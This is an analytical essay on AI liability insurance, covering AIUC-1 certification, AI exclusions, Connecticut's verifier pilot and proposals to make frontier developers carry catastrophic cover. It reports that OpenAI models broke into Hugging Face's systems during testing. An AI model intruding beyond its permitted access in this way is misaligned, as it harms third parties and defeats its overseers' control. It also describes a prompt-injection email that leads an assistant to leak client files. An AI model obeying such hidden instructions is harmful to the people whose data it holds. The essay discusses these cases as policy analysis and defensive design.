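According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in a company's safeguards, helps fix them, and then runs adversarial tests on its AI agent for hallucinations, leaked data and unsafe actions. An outside auditor such as Schellman, which earns fees from this work, then reviews the evidence.

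Some of the requirements are demanding. For example, independent experts have to test for hallucinations at least every three months, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. Others are weaker. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, which suggests that a company could meet it with a document alone. This matters little for a shop's chatbot, but it makes the certificate weak evidence of safety against catastrophic risks.

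The test counts are also less impressive than they sound. ElevenLabs doesn't say how many of its 5,835 tests its agents failed. If the tests were divided evenly, each category had about 417. Even if the agents passed every test in a category, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate for that category was below about 0.7 percent. The tests imitate attacks, so failures in ordinary calls may be much rarer. But ElevenLabs says its customers run more than three million voice agents, so even rare failures would happen often.

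The security specialist Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, has a more basic worry that the checking may not be independent. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which of its systems to certify. It also chooses and pays its auditor, who has an interest in being rehired. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and inflated many of the ratings.

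AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC's own money is at risk. Kvist says "leading insurers" offer the cover to companies that earn the certificate, so other firms probably bear at least part of the losses. Similarly, Armilla assesses the risk and underwriters at Lloyd's pay the claims. Those underwriters could stop working with an assessor whose customers keep causing losses, but they may not learn of the losses for several years.

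An ordinary AI auditor has even less at stake. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in Britain, and they believe few if any are officially accredited.

### Is there evidence of fewer losses?

No seller appears to have published evidence that its customers have fewer or smaller AI losses than similar uninsured companies. Dennis Bertram, who runs AI underwriting at Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette that this kind of cover has claims experience, but gave no figures. Most of the other products are less than two years old.

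Simply comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would also make the insurers look more effective than they are, because a company that can pass an AIUC-1 audit was probably more careful than average before it applied. A more informative study would compare companies just before and after certification, or compare those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed.

Older examples are encouraging but involve more than insurance. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded, introduced a standard in 1996 for devices that cut the power when wiring sparks, and the American electrical code began requiring them in 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Better wiring and newer houses probably helped too, and the standard was backed by law for most of that time, whereas AIUC-1 is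 voluntary.

### How much the insurer has at stake

Limits of $25 to $50 million are enough for many companies. The ten-person firm that writes discharge letters needed $5 million of cover to sell to a hospital. But Armilla's $25 million limit is the total for a company with several models, and a company that relies on a single model can get at most $5 million. Wolf River's lawsuit against Google sought $110 million, more than twice the highest of these limits.

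Low limits also weaken the insurer's influence on safety. The payments company with $30 million in assets could spend $2 million a year to cut the chance of a $100 million mistake from 5 to 2 percent. If the insurer can see this safeguard, it can lower the premium by at most the drop in its own expected losses, which is 3 percent of the policy's limit. The safeguard also reduces the company's expected loss of its own assets by $0.9 million a year.

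| Limit of the AI policy | Saving on the premium | Total saving | Does the company pay $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.9 million | No |
| $5 million | $0.15 million | $1.05 million | No |
| $25 million | $0.75 million | $1.65 million | No |
| $50 million | $1.5 million | $2.4 million | Yes |

The insurer could instead make the safeguard a condition of coverage, but a company with so little to lose might then go uninsured unless its clients objected.

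Trout and colleagues think large companies could get coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers agree on standards and share data. They describe this as achievable rather than likely.

### Does an exclusion lead to a replacement?

Insurers can exclude a risk and then sell explicit cover for it. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, gave the same account as CSIS, saying that insurers excluded cyber losses, created a new product for them, and are now applying the "same playbook" to AI. According to Trout and colleagues, Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand".

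Excluding AI losses from existing policies can make separate AI insurance worth buying. Suppose a marketing agency expects $10,000 a year in AI losses and thinks there's a 70 percent chance that its existing policy would cover them. A separate AI policy would save it only about $3,000 a year on average, so it wouldn't pay $13,000 for one. Once the existing policy excludes AI, the separate policy covers the whole $10,000 and also protects the agency against an unusually bad year, so it might be worth $13,000.

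Companies are moving to sell explicit AI insurance. Hinton reports that the San Francisco startup Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. In November the cyber insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Companies of that size had been poorly served. Months earlier, CSIS had complained that most AI policies didn't cover businesses that use somebody else's model.

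But insurers can offer explicit AI cover without excluding AI first. aiSure is eight years old, Armilla and AIUC both launched before insurers could use ISO's exclusions, and CFC went straight from silent to explicit cover. Exclusions also don't guarantee that replacement cover will be available. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions, and Verisk is considering further ones for AI agents. The existing products are expensive, and adverse selection could push their prices up further. A bakery's general policy may also cost the same after losing its AI cover, so buying that cover separately would mean paying for it twice.

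CSIS wants regulators to end silent coverage by a fixed date, as do Trout and colleagues. Under the CSIS proposal, insurers would have to declare for each kind of policy whether it covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. CSIS accepts that this would produce some new exclusions, as the Lloyd's rule on cyber did, but expects companies that can see a gap to demand cover for it. Such demand seems likely from a hospital supplier that has to prove it is insured, but less likely from a small company that nobody asks for proof, which may be content to save the premium.

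### Making good governance a condition

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, which gives its authors' views and not the OECD's, proposes that insurers give full cover only to companies that manage AI risk well. Such a company would check its data, document its models, test them for bias and vulnerability to attacks, monitor them, and plan for incidents. Insurers could borrow the requirements from existing guides, such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and charge less to companies that do more.

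Explicit AI insurance would correct the main weakness of both silent coverage and exclusions, which is that neither gives an insurer a reason to ask for safeguards. But the essay models it on cyber insurance and cites the "lengthy questionnaire" that cyber applicants receive as a good example. Schwarcz and Wolff found that such questionnaires often failed to reveal poor security. An AI questionnaire could have the same problem, because a company can have an excellent written AI policy that its engineers ignore.

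Conditions that an insurer can check would work better. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an AI agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and sending messages out or making important changes. If an accountant's assistant can read incoming email, open client files and send replies, an attacker could email it a hidden instruction to send him the files. The attack is much harder if the assistant can only draft replies for a person to send. An insurer could verify this from the assistant's permissions, which, like the age of a fuel tank, are much easier to check than a promise to be careful.

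Strict conditions can leave injured people without compensation. If the accountant quietly restores the assistant's power to send email and the files leak, the insurer may refuse to pay, leaving the clients no better off than under an exclusion. The insurer could reduce this problem by paying the clients and recovering some of the money from the accountant, or by charging a higher deductible to customers that break the rules. Either would protect the clients and still give the accountant a reason to follow the rules.

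The essay also warns against selling AI cover too eagerly. Before 2008, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments that they couldn't properly assess, and their guarantees made those investments more attractive. Explicit AI insurance could likewise make an unsafe product more attractive if customers treat the policy as proof of quality.

### Sharing records of what went wrong

No single insurer has enough AI claims to learn much from them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records with public reports, and cite anaesthesia as a precedent. A project in that field studied insurers' malpractice claims to find out how patients were being hurt, and its findings led to new safety practices. Trout and colleagues credit the project with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths and to lower premiums.

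CSIS and Trout and colleagues also propose a database of voluntary incident reports at NIST, modelled on one NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because NASA removes their names and they get some protection from penalties. CSIS would add compulsory reporting of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safe, also want regulators to require standardised incident reports.

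Such a database would help people find and fix common faults, but it would be less useful for setting prices than CSIS suggests. A hundred reports of invented refund policies might come from one million conversations or one billion, and an insurer can't tell which from voluntary reports. Insurers could calculate how often claims occur from pooled insurance records, because they know how many customers they have as well as how many claimed. They may not want to help competitors by sharing these records, although Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that private data soon loses its value.

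CSIS also says that AI reports need less secrecy than cyber reports because they don't help attackers. That is true of a report about a chatbot that invented a medical code, but a report about an agent that obeyed instructions hidden in an email could let others copy the trick until developers fix the flaw.

An incident database would be even more useful if most insurers excluded AI, because the losses would no longer appear in insurance claims.

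### Licensed verifiers and Connecticut's pilot

Testing an ordering chatbot costs more than an insurer could earn from covering one bakery. But if 5,000 bakeries use the same chatbot, a $50,000 test costs $10 per bakery. Insurers could rely on one trustworthy test and then ask each bakery a few questions about how it uses the chatbot.

CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations to do this kind of work. Fathom, which paid for the CSIS paper, developed the idea. Connecticut adopted it in a law signed on June 2, 2026. The state's consumer protection department may license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting on July 1, 2027. The state will say what harms to prevent, and the verifiers will write the technical criteria and check AI systems against them. Companies can choose whether to take part, and if someone sues a company that does, the verification counts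 as evidence in its favour. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to keep it.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so lenient verifiers would get more business. He also compares them to credit rating agencies, and argues that a government able to catch lenient verifiers would hardly need to hire them. He would rather have insurers do the checking, because they pay when they are wrong. CSIS answers that the state can withdraw a verifier's licence, and that Connecticut bars verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. It adds that an insurer relying on a certificate still has its own money at risk.

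The last point is the strongest, but it applies only if an insurer covers the system. If insurers exclude AI, nobody with money at stake checks the verifier's work, while its certificate still helps the company in court. A lenient verifier could then leave an injured customer worse off than having no verifier. Ohio is considering a bill that goes further than Connecticut's law. It would make courts presume that a verified company isn't liable for the kind of harm the verifier checked for. The injured person could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the verifier.

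Connecticut's pilot could still produce good evidence, which the market lacks, that verification predicts fewer losses. That would happen if insurers gave verified companies lower premiums and kept doing so after a few years of claims. But Connecticut was also among the states that approved the most AI exclusions, and its first verifiers will start work at least 18 months after insurers began using the exclusions.

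## Do exclusions affect the developers of the most powerful models?

Most of the businesses whose insurance policies exclude AI risks only use AI, and have no say in how developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Safety from catastrophic risks depends mainly on the decisions of a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have little insurance for their size, so an exclusion barely changes what they stand to lose. Some researchers want governments to require these developers to buy much more insurance.

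### What insurance the developers have

Developers buy ordinary business policies too. Trout, who works for AIUC, writes that developers can hardly sell to large customers without general liability and cyber cover. He also says brokers expect existing policies to pay for most kinds of AI loss seen so far. AI exclusions could remove that cover. But he considers it almost certain that these policies already exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If an AI system caused a power grid to fail, the developer's policy probably wouldn't pay even without an AI exclusion.

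In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. No newer figure seems to be public. The leading developers face claims in the billions, and new ones keep arriving. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children* (Jones, 2026) reports one group of lawsuits from October. OpenAI may not be able to buy much more cover. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged the policy, said insurers don't yet have enough capacity for companies like OpenAI.

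When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that catastrophic AI losses could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. Anthropic also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list almost every conceivable danger in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. They are better evidence about its insurance, since Anthropic knows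 what its own policies cover.

Both developers have had to consider using their own money. CSIS writes that Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from company funds and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says only that insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement, so it may have paid for part of it.

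Both have also reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. Suppose a developer puts $1 billion into a captive and then causes $1 billion of harm. The captive pays, and the developer's owners are $1 billion poorer, just as they would be without it. A captive keeps money ready for claims, and it can buy reinsurance. But it belongs to the developer, so it is unlikely to refuse cover for a risky model the developer wants to release.

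For the developers of the most powerful models, wealth matters more than insurance. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If it also had $300 million of AI cover, like OpenAI, an exclusion would reduce the money available for claims by about 0.2 percent, which is too little to affect how carefully Anthropic tests a model. An exclusion matters more to a start-up with $50 million in the bank and $100 million of cover, because it would remove two-thirds of the money that victims could collect.

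Exclusions could still reach large developers through their customers. A hospital that loses its insurance cover for AI might ask the developer to accept more liability. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses without limit), though these may be the copyright promises that several developers make. Customers' pressure would also mostly concern their own losses. A hospital wants a model that gets drug doses right, and has no particular reason to ask whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

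### Why a rich developer may take too little care

Suppose a developer with $131 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer only $655 million, because it can't pay more than the $131 billion it has. The gap could be much wider. Weil, a law professor, cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more.

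In 2025 Trout asked whether the developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that insurers cover for any one company. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could. He doubted that most of the start-ups could, and wasn't sure about OpenAI or Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion. His uncertainty about Anthropic is now out of date, because the company raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

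Trout had already concluded that a shortage of assets wasn't the main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and he thinks other pressures matter more.

The first is the race for customers, which gives developers a reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Trout cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. This evidence is suggestive, though journalists tend to report the worst cases and researchers often want more research. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic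 told investors extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does.

Safety research also helps competitors. Suppose a $100 million project would make five developers' models safer, and each would gain $60 million from it. The project is worth $300 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. A disaster at one AI developer could also turn the public against the others, just as the accident at Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear company. Each developer therefore benefits from its rivals' caution and has a reason to leave the expense to them.

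Developers who want only to benefit humanity can still release a dangerous model by mistake. If ten such developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them releases such a model. Trout adds that the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the risk.

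Developers may also hope for a government rescue if officials consider them essential to the economy or national security. But Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that the companies responsible got little government help beyond initial emergency services. He also notes that the worry about rescues partly conflicts with the worry about reputation, since a government under pressure to punish the industry is less likely to rescue it.

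### What already restrains them

A developer's owners can lose far more than the cash the company holds. If the $1 trillion disaster made Anthropic worthless, its shareholders would lose $965 billion at the valuation in its last funding round. Halving a 1 percent annual chance of that loss is worth $4.8 billion a year to them, almost as much as the $5 billion reduction in expected harm. On these numbers, selfish owners with a long view would want the company to take nearly the right amount of care even without an insurer.

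But the same valuation makes delay expensive. If the safeguard let a rival get ahead and reduced the company's value by 1 percent, the owners would lose $9.65 billion, about what the safeguard saves them in two years. The company's entire value of $965 billion is also only 6 percent of the harm from a $16 trillion disaster.

Governments can also restrain developers directly. According to CSIS, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models in 2026. California requires the largest developers to report their safeguards, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make them hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk. An insurer can threaten to cancel a developer's policy, but the developer can keep operating without it unless insurance is required.

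Developers sometimes hold back too. According to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks on AI. No insurer seems to have demanded this. The request fits Trout's view that a developer doesn't want to be careful alone, since mandatory checks would slow its rivals as well.

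### Who pays for the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while they were being tested. The break-in doesn't seem to have affected any customer data, so the main cost was probably the response. CSIS uses the case to show how unclear it is who pays when an AI system harms a company that never agreed to deal with the system's developer.

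OpenAI is the obvious candidate. Its standard terms limit what it owes a customer, but that limit doesn't apply to Hugging Face, which wasn't acting as a customer and had no contract with it. Without a contract, Hugging Face also has no promise to enforce, so it would have to persuade a court that OpenAI was negligent or liable on some other ground. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a complete log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing to improve the AI community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either when CSIS published its paper in September.

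Whether OpenAI's insurer would pay depends on the policy's wording. A review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their cyber and errors-and-omissions policies define a "user". If "user" means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own. With an AI exclusion, the insurer would not have to pay, but a company of OpenAI's size could still pay a claim like this one itself.

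An exclusion in Hugging Face's own policy could do more harm. A cyber insurer that pays for a break-in can usually sue whoever caused it, and insurers can afford a long lawsuit against a rich defendant. With an exclusion, Hugging Face would have to pay for its own response and decide whether to sue OpenAI without an insurer's help. If it couldn't afford to sue, OpenAI would avoid the cost. The exclusions for AI agents that Verisk is drafting could have this effect.

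### Making developers buy insurance

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. According to CSIS, he argues that insurers would examine the developers closely and push them to spend more on safety.

Weil makes a similar case. Developers couldn't pay damages for the largest harms they might cause, so he doesn't expect them to buy this cover voluntarily. Under his proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and insurers would judge how safe each developer was. They would reassess a developer whenever it changed the risk, for example by starting a much larger training run or letting anyone download a model. They would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, so a developer could save money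 by being more transparent.

According to Trout, Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after the developer has used up its own assets. Suppose a developer with $131 billion has $20 billion of such cover. In a $100 billion disaster, the developer pays everything, so the policy doesn't weaken its incentive to prevent such a disaster. In a $1 trillion disaster, victims get $151 billion instead of $131 billion, an increase of 15 percent. For a developer with only $500 million, the same policy would multiply the money available to victims by 41. Weil's proposal therefore addresses judgment-proofness much better for small developers than for the leading ones.

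Trout also wants compulsory cover, but warns that it could easily go wrong. He compares two versions:

| | The mandate he opposes | The mandate he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Harms | A wide range, including small mistakes | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude the named harms |
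| Captives | Count as insurance | Don't count |
| Likely seller | Several competing insurers | One specialised insurer |

Under the first version, he expects insurers to spread their attention over thousands of small customers and learn about the risk only as claims come in. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Under the second, one insurer would cover a few developers for billions of dollars each, so it would have to study the risk before the first disaster.

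Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell the second kind of policy. People in the industry told Trout that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but he expects cover to be unavailable much beyond $500 million. He would first encourage the developers to form their own mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could make insurers create a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share a risk that none would take alone. The nuclear power industry has one mutual and one joint underwriting association.

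Because all its members would gain from safety research, a mutual could fund the $100 million project that no single developer would pay for. Members would also vote on its board, which would give cautious developers some influence over a reckless one. Trout notes that insurers are exempt from much of American antitrust law, though the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse a developer as a member.

Trout calls it a "pyrrhic victory" if AI development halts because nobody will sell the required cover. Weil is less worried about developers slowing down, and thinks the system is working if a developer can't afford the premium for what it is doing. The two positions are compatible if the insurer bases its price on evidence about the developer. But if insurers refuse to cover any AI catastrophe, careful developers have to stop along with careless ones.

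### Would the insurer make a difference?

Both proposals depend on developers being legally liable for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that even compulsory insurance does little if developers don't expect courts to hold them liable. An insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to charge more to cover a dangerous model. Congress could therefore undermine an insurance mandate without repealing it, by protecting developers from lawsuits.

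A bigger difficulty is how little the insurer has at stake. The safeguard in the earlier example, which halves the 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, is worth very different amounts to the people who might pay for it:

| Who | Most they could lose | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| The developer, counting only its cash | $131 billion | $655 million |
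| An insurer with a $2 billion policy | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Four equally rich rivals, if they share the liability | $524 billion | $2.6 billion |

The insurer saves far less than the developer, so the money it has at risk can't be the reason to expect more care from it. Trout's better argument is that a developer has many concerns besides a rare disaster, while a mutual that insures nothing else would focus almost entirely on preventing one and isn't racing anyone. That seems plausible, but it applies equally to any independent inspector with engineers and the power to say no, including a government agency. Trout replies that an agency would struggle as well, because nearly all the expertise is in the industry, and that developers could lend engineers to a mutual. But developers might be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model.

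The last row of the table shows why Weil would also have the developers share liability. If one developer caused a disaster it couldn't pay for, all the others would have to contribute, as the owners of nuclear reactors must, which would give them a large financial reason to watch each other. But Trout points out that reactor owners didn't police each other effectively until after Three Mile Island, even though they already shared liability.

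#### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Nobody has claims data on AI catastrophes. Weil argues that insurers can cover them without knowing the exact probability, as long as they can set a price at which they are willing to sell the cover, as they did with the first satellites and reactors. He concedes that this doesn't work for the worst disasters. An insurer with $20 billion loses the same $20 billion whether the harm is $200 billion or $16 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between the two. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that the premium doesn't reflect.

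Trout answers that insurers can require specific precautions even if they can't set an accurate price. Even a crude premium would also discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but the effect might be small. At 10 percent a year, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million, a small expense for a developer with $131 billion. Halving the premium as a reward for better safeguards would save the developer $100 million. That could pay for some safety research, but it probably wouldn't make up for a month's delay in a race worth hundreds of billions.

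Weil also expects the precautions that prevent insurable losses to help against uninsurable ones. Protecting a model from theft, containing it during tests and monitoring what it does help with both, and he says the worst scenarios would involve the same failures as the Hugging Face intrusion. This is probably the best reason to think that $2 billion of cover could affect a trillion-dollar risk. The argument is weaker for dangers that would take new science to prevent, since Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI.

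#### Lobbying and weaker regulation

An insurer can reduce its losses by making customers safer or by making it harder to sue them. Trout doubts that lobbying to restrict lawsuits would be a serious problem. He says lawyers for injured people oppose it, and cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s which found that insurers had surprisingly little influence.

But that study concerned ordinary insurers. A mutual owned by the leading AI developers would combine their lobbying power with its own. Trout himself also worries that a single insurer covering all of them could limit its claims by keeping the industry's usual precautions modest, because courts in negligence cases often judge a company by what its competitors do. The insurer would want every developer to meet the standard, but might resist raising it. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which developers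 would pay for the harm however common their precautions were.

A successful private insurer could also weaken public regulation if legislators decided they no longer needed their own experts. Trout accepts that this is a real danger, but replies that insurers sometimes lobby for stricter rules, as they did for airbags, and that the threat of regulation helps keep private inspectors strict. A government would have to keep enough experts to make that threat credible, so the mandate wouldn't spare it that expense.

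### A public backstop

The largest losses would exceed what any mutual could pay. Trout and colleagues, who include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, suggest adding catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop and introduce it in stages. Insurers would bear losses up to a set industry-wide total, and the government would help pay for losses above that, much as it does for terrorism.

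The government could end up subsidising risk. Suppose it promises to pay up to $100 billion above what insurers cover, and a developer has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that uses all of it. The promise is worth $500 million a year. If the government charges nothing for it, a developer twice as likely to cause such a disaster gets twice the subsidy. Trout would have the government charge each developer according to its risk, which would work like a tax on danger. He thinks a fund that charges every developer the same rate would be the worst arrangement for safety, unless it came with strict regulation. But charging by risk would require the government to estimate the same risk that private insurers found too hard to price.

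CSIS also objects to copying the nuclear scheme too closely. American reactors are in known places under one regulator, and an accident happens at a single site, so officials can easily tell when the public money is due. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries, and someone would have to decide which losses came from the model and count towards the threshold.

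This objection is strongest for a fault that spreads through ordinary business uses. It is weaker for an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen, which people would recognise as a single disaster, although they might struggle to prove that a particular model helped cause it. Requiring operators to buy insurance, the first half of the nuclear scheme, may suit AI better than CSIS implies, because there are fewer leading AI developers than nuclear reactors.

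### Exclusions with and without a mandate

Trout expects that, without a mandate, insurers that notice catastrophic AI risks will exclude them. The largest developers would then rely on captive insurers and their own money, and would be about as careful as they are now. Smaller developers would have to pay very high premiums or go without cover. Some might lose customers who insist on cover, which would leave more of the market to the largest developers.

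An insurance mandate that allowed exclusions could be worse than no mandate. Trout thinks insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophic harms such as biological attacks. A developer could then obey the law with a policy that covered none of these harms, while legislators believed they had dealt with the problem.

If a mandate required developers to carry catastrophic cover without exclusions, AI exclusions in everyone else's policies could become useful. They would leave the risk with a specialised insurer, as homeowners' exclusions do for nuclear accidents, so the insurers of ordinary businesses wouldn't have to assess the risk from rogue models. But the mandated cover has to be large enough. If a developer with $131 billion of its own and a $2 billion policy caused $1 trillion of harm, a family with $100,000 of damage and an AI exclusion in its own policy would collect about $13,300,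 unless the government paid the rest.
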